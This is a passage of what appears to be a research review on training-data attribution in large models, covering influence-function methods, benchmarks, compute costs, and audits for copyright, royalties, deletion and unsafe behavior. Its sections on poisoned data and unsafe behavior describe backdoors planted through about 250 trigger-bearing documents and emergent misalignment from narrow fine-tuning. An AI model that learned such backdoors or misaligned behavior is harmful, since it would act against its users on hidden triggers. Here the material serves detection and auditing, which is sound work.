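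Chang and colleagues tested these corrections by searching 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the sources of facts. The second column below shows the mean reciprocal rank. Each query scores 1 if the first result that states the fact is ranked first, 1/2 if it is ranked second, and so on, and the scores are then averaged. The third column shows the average change in the probability of the right answer after one more training step on a retrieved sentence.

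| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% |
| Compressed gradients, no corrections | 0.064 | +0.35% |
| Scaled to length 1 | 0.266 | +0.65% |
| Scaled, with optimizer and ordinary curvature corrections | 0.295 | +0.87% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% |
| BM25 (text matching) | 0.592 | +0.41% |

TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 when it only had to pick out the right sentences from about 300 wrong ones. A method can look useful on a small set of candidates and fail completely on a large one. Chang and colleagues attribute most of TRAK's failure to the lack of scaling and to the way it measures loss over a whole passage.

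After scaling, a score measures an example's effect on the query relative to its effect on the model as a whole, so adding up the scores no longer predicts what removing the examples would do. The scaled rankings still did better in the test with an extra training step, even though that test involves no scaling, so scaling probably removes noise as well.

### Estimates without a Hessian

In a large network, many changes to the parameters leave the loss unchanged. The curvature in those directions is zero, so the Hessian has no inverse. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) proposes an alternative to classical influence functions that doesn't need the inverse. It samples many slightly altered versions of the finished model, favoring those with low loss, and gives a document a high score if the loss on the document and the loss on the query tend to rise and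 fall together across them. The paper reports that this method is as accurate as the best classical ones and that its computation grows more slowly with model size.

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, estimate the effects of whole subsets of the data and work back to single examples:

1. Draw overlapping random subsets of the training data.
2. For each subset, learn a small adjustment to the model's output, calculated from its hidden states, that improves its predictions on that subset and changes little else.
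3. Apply each adjustment to the query and record how the loss changes.
4. Find example scores that explain these changes while keeping most scores at zero.

The last step is to infer which documents affect a query from which subsets affect it. Suppose only one of seven documents matters, and each belongs to a different combination of three subsets. If the first and third subsets affect the query but the second doesn't, the document must be the one that is in only the first and third. But if two documents can matter, one that is only in the first subset and another that is only in the third would produce the same pattern.

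STRIDE therefore relies on each output having few influential training examples. In its largest test, it used 1,000 subsets for about 11.4 million examples. Dagli and colleagues justify that number of subsets by assuming about 50 influential examples per query. That assumption is plausible for a rare fact, but less so for one that thousands of documents repeat. The adjustments also only imitate training on a subset. Dagli and colleagues fit them without retraining any models and retrain only afterwards, as a test.

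### The cost for 15 trillion tokens

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the resources needed for a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, assuming they grow in proportion to the data. A GPU-hour is one hour on one A100.

| Method | Preparation | Storage | 256 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Estimating the curvature | 89 gigabytes | 170 million GPU-hours |
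| LoGra | 890,000 GPU-hours | 52,500 terabytes | 26,000 GPU-hours |
| TrackStar | At least one gradient pass | 8,200 terabytes | Not reported |

With 10,000 A100s, EK-FAC would take almost two years to answer the 256 queries. LoGra would take about 89 hours to prepare and then less than three hours to answer them. Its preparation takes about as much computation as one pass of training, since both compute a gradient for every token. MAGIC takes as much computation as three to five training runs for each query.

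Storage is a bigger obstacle for LoGra. At the cloud prices that Choe and colleagues quote, the preparation would cost about $3.5 million, and storing the compressed gradients would cost about $14 million a year. A developer would also have to recompute the gradients for every new version of the model, because they depend on its parameters.

TrackStar needs less storage because it keeps only 65,536 numbers per passage, whatever the passage's length. Chang and colleagues used passages averaging about 440 tokens. Using 1,000-token documents would reduce the storage to about 3,600 terabytes, but each gradient would blend more relevant and irrelevant text. The 65,536 numbers may also be too few. Accuracy had begun to level off at 65,536 numbers for models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters, but it was still rising for the 8-billion-parameter model when Chang and colleagues ran out of memory.

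The Bayesian method avoids storing gradients but has to measure the loss on every document again for each altered model. Each round of measurements takes about a third as much computation as a training pass, so a sample of 100 altered models would take about as much as 33 training runs, although the same sample could be used for many queries.

Few studies have tried anything close to this scale. Chang and colleagues ran about 5,400 queries against all 160 billion tokens of their model's training data, about 1% of the 15 trillion tokens in the example. Choe and colleagues used a model of the same size but searched only a billion tokens. Dagli and colleagues applied STRIDE to a model with 32 billion parameters, but only to produce illustrative examples.

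### Predicting the results of retraining

A method that can search a whole corpus may still rank the documents badly. Dagli and colleagues tested this by pretraining small language models on random subsets of their data and calculating the LDS, which measures how well a method's scores predict the order of the results. The last column is for GTE, a text-embedding model that compares the meaning of texts without using the trained model.

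| Parameters | Training tokens | STRIDE | LoGra | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 286 million | 2.7 billion | 0.158 | 0.113 | 0.101 |
| 537 million | 5.8 billion | 0.179 | 0.127 | 0.113 |
| 897 million | 10.9 billion | 0.160 | 0.114 | 0.103 |
| 1.38 billion | 18.2 billion | 0.167 | 0.114 | 0.128 |

Accuracy didn't get noticeably worse as the models and datasets grew, but it was low throughout. For the largest model, text embeddings, which use no information about the model, did better than LoGra. STRIDE had the highest average score at every size, though its scores varied widely between queries (the standard deviation was 0.13 for the largest model).

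Training randomness lowers these scores, but it probably can't explain all of the shortfall. If the variance between seeds is r times the variance between subsets, even a perfect prediction of the average result can have a correlation of only about

1/√(1 + r)

with the results of single runs. For randomness alone to hold a perfect method down to 0.167, r would have to be about 35. The typical ratios that Vary and colleagues measured on other models ranged from 0.19 to 3.43.

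Results for EK-FAC vary even more. It was the most accurate method in Choe and colleagues' tests on small models, including a GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia text, but did no better than chance in Ilyas and Engstrom's single-run test on Gemma-2B. The tests had different targets, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that a method's good score on one model is weak evidence of how well it will do on another.

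### When there are many parameters per example

Part of the error comes from the influence function itself and appears even in simple models where the Hessian can be computed exactly. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) shows that the formula underestimates the effect of removing training examples when a model has about as many parameters as examples, or more. The formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, but removing an example also removes its contribution to the curvature, so the remaining examples constrain the parameters less than the formula assumes.

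Their correction divides each example's estimated effect by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, roughly its share of the curvature in the directions it affects. In the model that predicts the mean of 2, 4 and 9, each example has a leverage of 1/3. The influence function estimated a drop of 4/3 in the prediction from deleting the 9. Dividing by 2/3 gives 2, the exact drop. In linear regression, the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, so the correction matters most for models with many parameters. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested it on images, text and sound, but only with logistic regression, where it was much more accurate than the ordinary formula.

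A later analysis gives the size of the error. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, consider logistic regression with random bell-shaped inputs, n examples and d parameters. If someone removes k examples at random, the error in the estimated parameters is roughly

√(kd) × (k + d) / n²,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The true change in the parameters is about √(kd)/n in this setting, so the error is about (k + d)/n of the change. More data therefore makes the influence function more accurate, while more parameters and larger removals make it less accurate.

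The proof requires k and d to be far below √n. For 15 billion documents, √n is about 122,000, so a language model with billions of parameters is far from meeting this condition. Still, TRAK treats a network as a model of this kind, so it can have the same error, plus any error from the substitution.

### Benchmarks that favor different methods

Because retraining takes so much computation, many researchers test attribution on practical tasks instead. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on choosing training data, finding harmful examples and tracing facts. No method was best at everything, and alternatives that needed less computation often did as well. When used to choose pretraining data for a model with 1 billion parameters, for example, gradient similarity raised average accuracy from 46.7% to 47.6% but took 11 times as much computation as random selection. A simple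 classifier that looked for educational text reached 47.7% with only 7% more computation than random selection.

Small changes to the test also affected the results. To find harmful examples, Jiao and colleagues compared the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter model on different texts. This method scored 0.989 out of 1 when the other examples were ordinary conversations, but 0.585 when they included polite refusals of harmful requests, which resemble the harmful examples in style. The score of a classifier built to detect harmful text fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

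To test fact tracing, Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the training documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that matching words would help less. With the 8-billion-parameter model, 31% of the supporting documents appeared in the top 50 results from BM25, a word-matching method, compared with 63% for similarity between scaled gradients. Chang and colleagues had earlier found that BM25 did better on real facts.

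Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) found the opposite of Chang and colleagues' result on influence in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They trained a small GPT-2-style model on Wikipedia text and measured how much an extra training step on a retrieved passage changed the probability of a generated sentence, up or down. BM25's top passage changed it by 159% on average, TrackStar's by 3.9% and a random passage by 1.6%. Unlike Chang and colleagues, they used a version of TrackStar without the curvature adjustment for the type of query, and traced whole sentences instead of short answers. The studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference caused the reversal.

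### Little agreement between methods

If the methods all measured the same thing with different amounts of error, their rankings should resemble one another. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested this in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* with 12 methods from four families, which rely on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters on five datasets, and compared the methods on 1,000 documents for each combination of model and dataset.

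When methods agreed, they were mostly from the same family. Rankings from gradients had almost no correlation with rankings from text embeddings. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for the pairing of shared words and text embeddings. The pattern was similar for all seven models, so it doesn't seem to be specific to one architecture.

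Using a text search to pick candidate documents and an influence estimate to rank them can save computation, but the search may discard the documents that the influence estimate would have ranked highest.

Some pairs of gradient methods had almost no rank correlation, yet each method's scores predicted well which of two documents the other would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the full ranking. But their test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so two methods that rank documents in exactly opposite orders would count as predicting each other perfectly. An accuracy of 75% means that the two methods order either about 75% or about 25% of pairs the same way. If the average correlation is near zero, the order is probably reversed for some queries.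 Such reversals would be a serious disagreement for someone who wants to know whether a document made an output more or less likely.

### One fact in fifty documents

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, argue that the benchmarks conflict because they differ in too many ways. Their Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) changes one property of the training data at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, on invented facts, so the model could learn each fact only from the documents stating it.

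The facts in one task were made-up functions that always return the same value, and those in the other were rules for sorting objects, such as sending stalled vehicles to a particular queue. Yu and colleagues wrote between 1 and 50 differently worded documents for each fact and asked about it in a form that none of these documents used. For the functions, they could also add distractors in the same form as the question but about an irrelevant function. They measured recall, the share of a fact's N documents that a method ranked in its top N.

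With 50 functions and no distractors, increasing the number of documents per fact from one to 50 reduced TRAK's recall from about 0.9 to below 0.1 and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero at every level of repetition and also lowered EK-FAC's. On the sorting rules, no gradient method exceeded 0.32. Increasing the number of facts affected recall much less than repeating each one.

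Chang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real pretraining data. TrackStar returned fewer supporting passages for facts that appeared at least 10,000 times than for facts that appeared 100 to 1,000 times. Ambiguous questions explain some of this, but the researchers also suspect that the model learned common facts early, leaving only small gradients by the end of training.

Yu and colleagues found that the evidence was still there, but that the usual score buried it. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and the score averages over all of them. The usual loss also gives those few tokens very little weight. If the model gives a token probability p, then

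gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds,

where the negative log-odds is −log[p/(1 − p)]. Suppose the finished model gives the token that states the answer a probability of 99%, and an arbitrary number elsewhere in the document a probability of 20%. The usual loss multiplies the answer's gradient by 0.01 and the number's by 0.8. The better the model has learned the fact, the less the answer counts. This may be why repetition does so much damage, since repetition makes the model more certain.

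They therefore calculated the documents' gradients with the negative log-odds and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. These are the recall figures for a simple gradient comparison, with 50 functions, 50 documents for each and distractors:

| Loss | All tokens | Top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Making both changes finds every document, while making only one does not. Averaged over all the settings, the two changes raised recall by 35 percentage points for TrackStar and 72 for the simple gradient comparison, the smallest and largest gains among the six methods. The sorting rules remained harder, and the methods did best on them with more than 10 tokens.

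The correction changed neither the trained models nor the documents, so the drop in recall came from the estimators. Repetition hadn't erased the evidence linking the documents to the answer. The failure of current methods on redundant data is therefore poor evidence that attribution is impossible in principle. But perfect recall here means finding all 50 documents, not identifying one of them as the source. Even better estimators can't identify a single source if the documents are interchangeable.

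Finding 50 documents among a few thousand is also much easier than finding them among billions. BM25 did well on CATT too, because the invented names and unusual words made the documents easy to identify. Yu and colleagues tested only one-token answers, after fine-tuning on a single task. They also point out that someone tracing a real output has no known answers to use when choosing the number of tokens.

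### Support and effect

CATT measures whether a method finds the documents that state a fact, not what would happen without them. When 50 documents state the same fact, a low score for each could be an accurate estimate of its leave-one-out effect, even though it counts as a failure under CATT. The corrected score also no longer estimates what the influence function originally did, which is the effect of giving a document more weight in the loss that the model actually trained on.

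Yu and colleagues therefore also tested the new loss by retraining. On FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark of real facts, they removed the documents that each method ranked highest and measured how much the retrained model's accuracy fell. For the largest removals, the new loss increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK. With both changes, the drop increased from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the simple gradient comparison. Averaging only the top tokens made little difference in this test. The new loss thus helps find sets of documents that together affect accuracy, perhaps because it restores weight to tokens that had large gradients earlier in training, before the model had learned them. The test doesn't measure the effect of any single document.

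For some purposes, an investigator needs only a supporting document. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) distinguish finding one from measuring influence. They trained nine models on invented encyclopedia articles and added decoys that kept an article's topic and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed for the answer. The best ordinary search method placed a correct source in its top ten for 37% of responses, compared with 52% for a ranker trained to reject such decoys. Even a perfect ranker of this kind wouldn't show that the model needed the document to produce its response.

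Dagli and colleagues planted copies of math problems in a model's fine-tuning data, then searched for them with a method that compares texts. The method found 90% of the copies of problems that the model had memorized and 94% of the copies of problems that it hadn't. The search showed that a problem was in the training data, but not whether the model had learned anything from it.

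## What different audits need to establish

Finding a copied math problem in the training data is enough for someone checking whether a developer trained on test questions, but not for an author claiming a share of the revenue. The table compares five audits. Its entries on tolerable error are judgments based on each audit's purpose, not legal standards.

| Audit | Unit | Evidence needed | Tolerable error | Access needed | Is single-output, single-example attribution needed? |
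|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an output copy a work? | One work, with its reproductions | Close similarity, and proof that the developer had the work | Very few false matches | The output and the work, plus training records to prove possession | It concerns a single output, but needs no estimate of influence |
| How should royalties be divided? | One rights holder's catalog | The catalog's effect on all outputs in a billing period | Random errors can average out, but consistent bias can't | The model, the licensed data, and retraining to check the scores | No |
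| Which data caused an unsafe behavior? | A group or kind of examples | Less of the behavior after retraining on changed data | Many false alarms | The data for the relevant training stage, and the checkpoint before it | No |
| Did someone plant poisoned data? | The whole planted set | A trigger that changes behavior, the documents that taught it, and their origin | Many false alarms, very few misses | All the training data, with records of where it came from | No |
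| Does deleted data still have an effect? | Everything the request covers, with copies | A verified training run without the data | Almost none, if the promise is complete removal | The full training record | No |

### Copying

A copyright claim starts with one output and one work, so an auditor can compare them directly. For text, the auditor can also compare the output with all of the model's training data. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its OLMo language models, finds word-for-word matches between the two. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows. This sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes about 42 steps for 4 trillion tokens.

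OLMoTrace looks for the longest stretches of the output that appear word for word in the training data, favors those with uncommon words, and shows the documents that contain them. A match for an unusual forty-word sentence is hard to explain as chance, unlike a match for a common phrase such as "was born in". The search very reliably shows whether the words are in the data, but it misses paraphrases and doesn't show which document the model learned from. Schoenegger and Roth point out that researchers use word matching because it works on datasets as large as those used to train language models.

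A separate legal question is whether the model itself is a copy of the work. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, describe two conflicting decisions from November 2025. A Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics that it had output, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. US courts haven't decided the question. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy in a model only if someone can extract the work in a straightforward way. They call this the most likely result under current law, but unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented defendants in several US cases about AI training.

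How straightforward it is to get a particular passage from a model is a matter of degree, because the model usually picks each token at random according to its probability. If the model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 99%, it will produce the passage in about 61% of attempts. At 90% per token, it will produce it about once in 190 attempts, and at 50%, about once in 10¹⁵.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured memorization of 200 books in 14 models whose weights are public. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some books entirely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. It could reproduce almost all of that book when given only the first few words.

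*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that extracting a work from a model doesn't by itself establish that the model holds a copy, because the user chooses what to ask for and may supply part of the work in the prompt. Auditors therefore have good reason to report the prompt along with the output. Completing a poem from its first half is weaker evidence that the model holds a copy than reciting it from the title. The objection is weaker for the Harry Potter result, because the prompt supplied almost none of the text.

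### Access to the work

A US plaintiff with no direct evidence of copying can rely on similarity together with access, meaning the defendant had an opportunity to copy the work. Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access". If so, a developer could train on protected works, sell substitutes for them and avoid liability, as long as the training set was large enough for attribution decay.

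Training records can directly prove that a developer had access to a copyrighted work, even if no output depends on that work. Lemley and Cooper note that defendants in the training cases concede that their training data contains copies, and defend the copying as fair use. A defendant who has admitted access can't refute it by showing that an output can't be traced to the work.

In a dispute over whether a similar output came from copying or coincidence, a developer might argue coincidence by showing that a model trained without the plaintiff's file generates the same picture. But as in the Hockney example, the picture could still derive from parodies or photographs of the work. A fair test would omit all of these too. Finding them would require a similarity search, and Dai and Gifford found that this method's false attribution rate rises with the amount of data.

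### Royalties

In September 2025, the Swedish music rights society STIM signed a license with Songfox, a start-up that generates songs (Desmarais, 2025). The license requires Songfox to use attribution software from an outside company, Sureel. CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence* says that "each AI output can be traced back" to the works that influenced it.

STIM's own explanation of the payments is more cautious. It divides the money for training equally among all the licensed works. Only the money for generated music depends on attribution, which STIM calls "relatively new and untested". Where attribution isn't reliable, STIM will divide that money according to how the AI service used the works in training. For now, it asks licensees for monthly analyses so that it can evaluate the technology.

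The available description of Sureel's method comes from a patent. According to *Generating Music, Paying Musicians*, a developer must build the software into the training process, where it learns "static attribution vectors" that help determine each work's percentage of influence on an output. Like a Shapley share, this percentage is a share of credit, so it depends on the rule for dividing credit as well as on the model. The article reports no test of the percentages against retraining, and the license was too new for examples of payments. Sureel's software also can't help musicians collect money from Suno and Udio, two music generators trained without it. A Canadian scheme is at an earlier stage. Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) describes a partnership to develop tools for consent, attribution and reporting.

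In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether current attribution methods are accurate enough for royalties. They fine-tuned Stable Audio Open, an audio generator, on the catalogs of 22 artists, then retrained it 22 times, leaving out a different catalog each time. For 200 generated pieces, they compared the change in loss with the scores from EK-FAC and D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for diffusion models.

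They judge the scores by their informativeness, which is the slope of the line that best predicts a catalog's true contribution from its score. If the errors are random and unrelated to the contribution, it is

informativeness = SNR / (1 + SNR),

where SNR is the variance of the true contributions divided by the variance of the errors. The recommended royalty rate is

royalty rate = informativeness / risk aversion,

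with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Risk aversion measures how strongly an artist prefers steady payments, and a fixed fee makes up the rest of the payment. With a risk aversion of 2, perfect attribution would justify a rate of 50%. The median SNR in the experiment was about 0.05, which gives an informativeness of 0.048 and a rate of 2.4%.

At most one of the 22 catalogs had scores accurate enough to make royalties better than a fixed fee, and none did at a risk aversion of 2. Zhang and colleagues got similar results with a model that writes melodies and harmonies, the catalogs of 100 artists, and two other attribution methods. They estimate that the signal-to-noise ratio would have to rise 25- to 40-fold to capture half of the possible benefit from better attribution.

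The two audio methods, EK-FAC and D-TRAK, ranked catalogs about equally well, but the sizes of their scores differed roughly 1,000-fold. A platform could correct for a common multiplier by scaling all payments to fit the available money. It would be harder to correct the scores for six artists under EK-FAC and three under D-TRAK, where higher scores went with lower true contributions. Some of the disagreement may come from the retraining, since there was only one new model for each omitted catalog and training randomness can affect the result.

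Better attribution alone wouldn't lead a platform to pay royalties. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their model, a platform that only wants to maximize its expected profit always does best with a fixed fee, because artists would want compensation for the risk that comes with royalties. The recommended rate applies only if the platform, an auditor or a regulator also wants payments to reflect artists' contributions.

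### Recording what goes into an output

Some systems avoid the problem by recording the material they use for each output. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) evaluates MixAudio, a music generator that takes existing music as input and keeps a record of it. The outputs had the musical characteristics the inputs were meant to provide, and a separate audit found few unrecorded reproductions of training tracks. The paper still warns that the records "should not be taken on trust" and calls for human review of important decisions. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) describes input records and output audits as complementary, but says neither fully accounts for the influence of training data or what creators are owed.

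*Attribution in the Age of AI*, by Jack Hardinges and Irina Bejan, makes a similar case for optimism. Creative Commons, the organization behind a widely used family of copyright licenses, published it in July 2026. It argues that AI systems can credit their sources, "Not perfectly, and not always", but often enough that nobody should accept missing credit as inevitable, mainly because many systems now retrieve web pages or files before answering. Anthropic's Claude, for example, divides retrieved text into numbered chunks and can cite the chunks that support a claim. Pleias-RAG, a family of small open models, writes the answer and supporting quotations together, but the quotations may not be exact.

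In one study, more than 30% of responses from leading search-enabled models gave no sources. Developers could fix many of those omissions without any advance in attribution research. But a citation only shows that a retrieved page supports the answer. The model may have learned the same fact from training documents, and the citation doesn't credit the people who wrote them.

### Unsafe behavior

Suppose a developer discovers that a model praises dangerous plans. Tracing one bad response could lead to documents that share its wording or format instead of those that taught the behavior. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) therefore traces a direction in the model's internal states that corresponds to a concept. One way to find such a direction is with a linear probe, a simple classifier that might learn, for instance, to distinguish the internal states for harmful responses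 from those for harmless ones. The method then estimates how each training example influences the model along that direction, instead of how it influences the loss on one response.

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on ordinary post-training data and on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. The method performed about as well as classical influence functions. Kowal and colleagues also show mathematically that some simpler methods, such as scoring examples directly with a probe, approximate it. According to FAR.AI's summary of the paper, these simpler methods run more than 20 times as fast as gradient-based methods and remain competitive when the training and test data come from similar domains, but perform worse when the two differ significantly.

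Behaviors that arise from ordinary data can be much harder to trace. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports tests of language-model judges, probes and gradient methods such as EK-FAC. For most behaviors, removing the documents these methods selected worked no better than removing random ones. One target was the phrase "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the documents didn't make the model say the phrase any less. The model may have learned the habit from many documents that express the same attitude in other words. The methods worked when the researchers mixed data that causes emergent misalignment with harmless data, so success with planted examples is weak evidence that a method can trace behaviors that arise naturally.

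Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* describes a more realistic test. A harmful behavior appeared in the OLMo 2 models during direct preference optimization, a training stage that uses pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Goodfire ranked the pairs with several methods. For each method, it either removed the top 30,000 pairs or swapped their accepted and rejected answers, then reran the stage from the checkpoint that preceded it. This kind of test is practical for an auditor because it repeats only one stage. The ranking can also contain many errors, because removing a few thousand harmless pairs rarely matters if the behavior disappears and the model remains useful.

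### Poisoned data

An attacker who plants documents in the training data can give a model a backdoor, which means it behaves normally until a prompt contains a trigger phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested this by pretraining models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. In every case, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

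If each poisoned document had 1,000 tokens, the 250 documents would make up about one millionth of the largest training set. A small share of the data can therefore have a large effect if the model learns how to respond to the trigger only from that share. Removing one poisoned document would probably change very little, so the auditor has to find all of them.

An auditor who inspects training documents at random is unlikely to find the poisoned ones. If 250 were hidden among 15 billion, an auditor who read a million would have only a 1.7% chance of finding even one. An auditor who knows the trigger can search for it in seconds. Without the trigger, they need another lead, such as a group of documents that push the model toward the same strange response.

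In an audit for poisoned data, missing a poisoned document does much more harm than flagging a clean one. If an attacker planted 500 documents and an audit found half of them, the remaining 250 might still be enough to create the backdoor. Discarding 10,000 clean documents along with the poisoned ones would remove less than a millionth of the 15 billion documents. Influence estimates can narrow the search, but proving that someone planted the documents requires records of who published them and when.

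### Deleted data

Someone who asks a developer to delete their data may want assurance that it no longer affects the model. Dai and Gifford point out that, in a conventional model, removing a document's influence completely requires training a new model from scratch. With good records, though, a developer could restart from the last checkpoint before the model first trained on the document. The developer would have to repeat only a tenth of the run if that checkpoint was 90% of the way through training, but all of it if the document was in the first batch.

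Testing a model's outputs can't prove that the data is gone. If the model also learned the same thing from other documents, its outputs could be the same whether or not the data was deleted. Membership inference misses many individual documents, and the weights can't prove deletion either, because training histories can be forged. An auditor needs to check the training run that produced the new model, including whether the deletion request covered copies of the data, because a retrained model can learn a deleted address from another page.

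Output tests are still useful for finding failures. If a model that was meant to be cleaned of private data recites a private letter from a short prompt, the cleaning was incomplete. But a model that passes a thousand such tests may fail the next one, and extracting even one person's medical record could do serious harm.

### What disclosure laws require

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, whether they include copyrighted or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected the data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's template asks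 for the main datasets and, for text scraped from the web, the top 10% of domains by amount of content.

Neither law requires developers to attribute individual outputs. A musician could learn that a developer used a certain website but not whether a particular song was in the data, let alone whether it affected a generated track. *Music Metadata Minefield* finds that the AI Act's transparency rules aren't practical or enforceable enough to improve copyright attribution for AI-generated music.

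Some developers voluntarily disclose more about their sources. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, the larger Stable Audio 3 models were trained on licensed music from AudioSparx and Creative Commons recordings from Freesound. Such disclosures can help establish access, but dividing royalties or verifying a deletion would require more detailed records.

### One hundred disputes or ten million outputs a day

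If tracing one output takes as much computation as training the model once, then tracing an output of the earlier model, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations, or 50 hours on 10,000 chips. The dollar figures assume $2 per chip-hour.

| | 100 disputed outputs | 10 million outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | 7.2 × 10³⁰ |
| Time on 10,000 chips | 208 days | 57,000 years |
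| Price | $100 million | $10 trillion |

A court could conceivably order the first of these in a dispute worth billions, but a service that generated ten million outputs a day would need 208 billion chips to do it for every output. MAGIC's metagradients would take three to five times as much computation as the table assumes. Estimates from stored gradients take far less computation, but still too much to run for every output. The same service would need about 42 million A100s to run LoGra at the rate estimated earlier, about 100 A100-hours per query, unless larger batches of queries made the search more efficient.

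A royalty scheme can avoid most of this computation because it only needs totals. *Computational Copyright* (2023) describes how Spotify totals its revenue and then divides it among copyright owners. An AI service could do something similar by adding the gradients of a month's outputs, weighted by revenue, and tracing the sum. As with Chen and colleagues' mixtures of queries, one backward pass would give the same totals as 300 million separate ones. If the outputs had 1,000 tokens each, computing their gradients would take about 2% as much computation as training.

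Using less computation doesn't solve the accuracy problem, since no one has made metagradients work over a training run of a million steps. Monthly totals also couldn't settle a dispute about one song. A service could use totals to calculate payments and run the compute-intensive analysis only on the few outputs that someone challenges.

### Choosing a method to suit a claim

Many attribution methods give conflicting results, so an interested party could choose one that favors its side and still report the result accurately. An author who wants to be paid could use text or audio similarity, which can find a match even if the work had no effect on the output. A developer who doesn't want to pay could measure the effect of removing one work at a time, which is close to zero if the data is redundant.

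Suppose a song had no effect, and each method has a 5% chance of placing it among the top 5% of sources. With 12 independent methods, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

Methods from the same family often agree, so 12 real methods would give fewer than 12 independent chances. Even four independent methods would give a 19% chance, and someone could make more attempts by changing the behavior, the unit or the cutoff.

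The companies that provide attribution can also have a stake in the result. CISAC described the attribution technology used under STIM's license as "neutral, third-party". In June 2026, Warner Music Group (2026) announced an agreement to buy Sureel, though it said Sureel would remain a standalone platform serving the wider industry. Sony AI's *Protecting Creators' Rights in the Age of AI* describes research on attributing the outputs of music generators. Sony AI belongs to the same group as Sony Music, one of the companies that sued Suno and Udio.

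Monica Corton, a music publishing executive, argues in *What does an attribution engine actually do?* that whoever runs an attribution system should have no connection to any AI platform or rights holder. She also points out that mathematical similarity, causal influence and what listeners recognize are different things, and that the industry hasn't agreed how to weigh them. So even an auditor with no financial stake could favor one side by choosing similarity over causal influence.

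The parties should agree on the output, the unit, the behavior, the method and the threshold before anyone sees a score. The auditor would also need the training data, code, data order, seeds and checkpoints. When training ends, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of these files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The hash would reveal later edits but not records that were false from the start. To catch false records, the auditor would have to rerun parts of the training.

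An auditor also needs to test the method on the model in question. They could choose several catalogs, retrain the model without each one, and check whether the scores predicted the order and size of the changes. They could also include songs that the developer never used, to see how often the method credits them. This is feasible for a model like the one Zhang and colleagues used, which took 23 fine-tuning runs, but not for a large language model, where an auditor might have to test only a single training stage or a smaller model.

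Someone other than the creators also has to calculate the scores. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under the contracts they study, creators who report their own scores can gain by making them look steadier than they are, without changing the average. They suggest leaving the calculation to the platform, or having an outside auditor, a collection society or a regulator oversee it. But a platform has reasons to prefer low payments, and a collection society represents only some rights holders.

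Warner's purchase doesn't show that Sureel's scores favor Warner. An auditor could check by retraining the model several times, each time leaving out the catalog of Warner or another company, and comparing the effects with Sureel's scores for those catalogs. Sureel's technology is proprietary, so the auditor would need cooperation from both Sureel and the AI developer.
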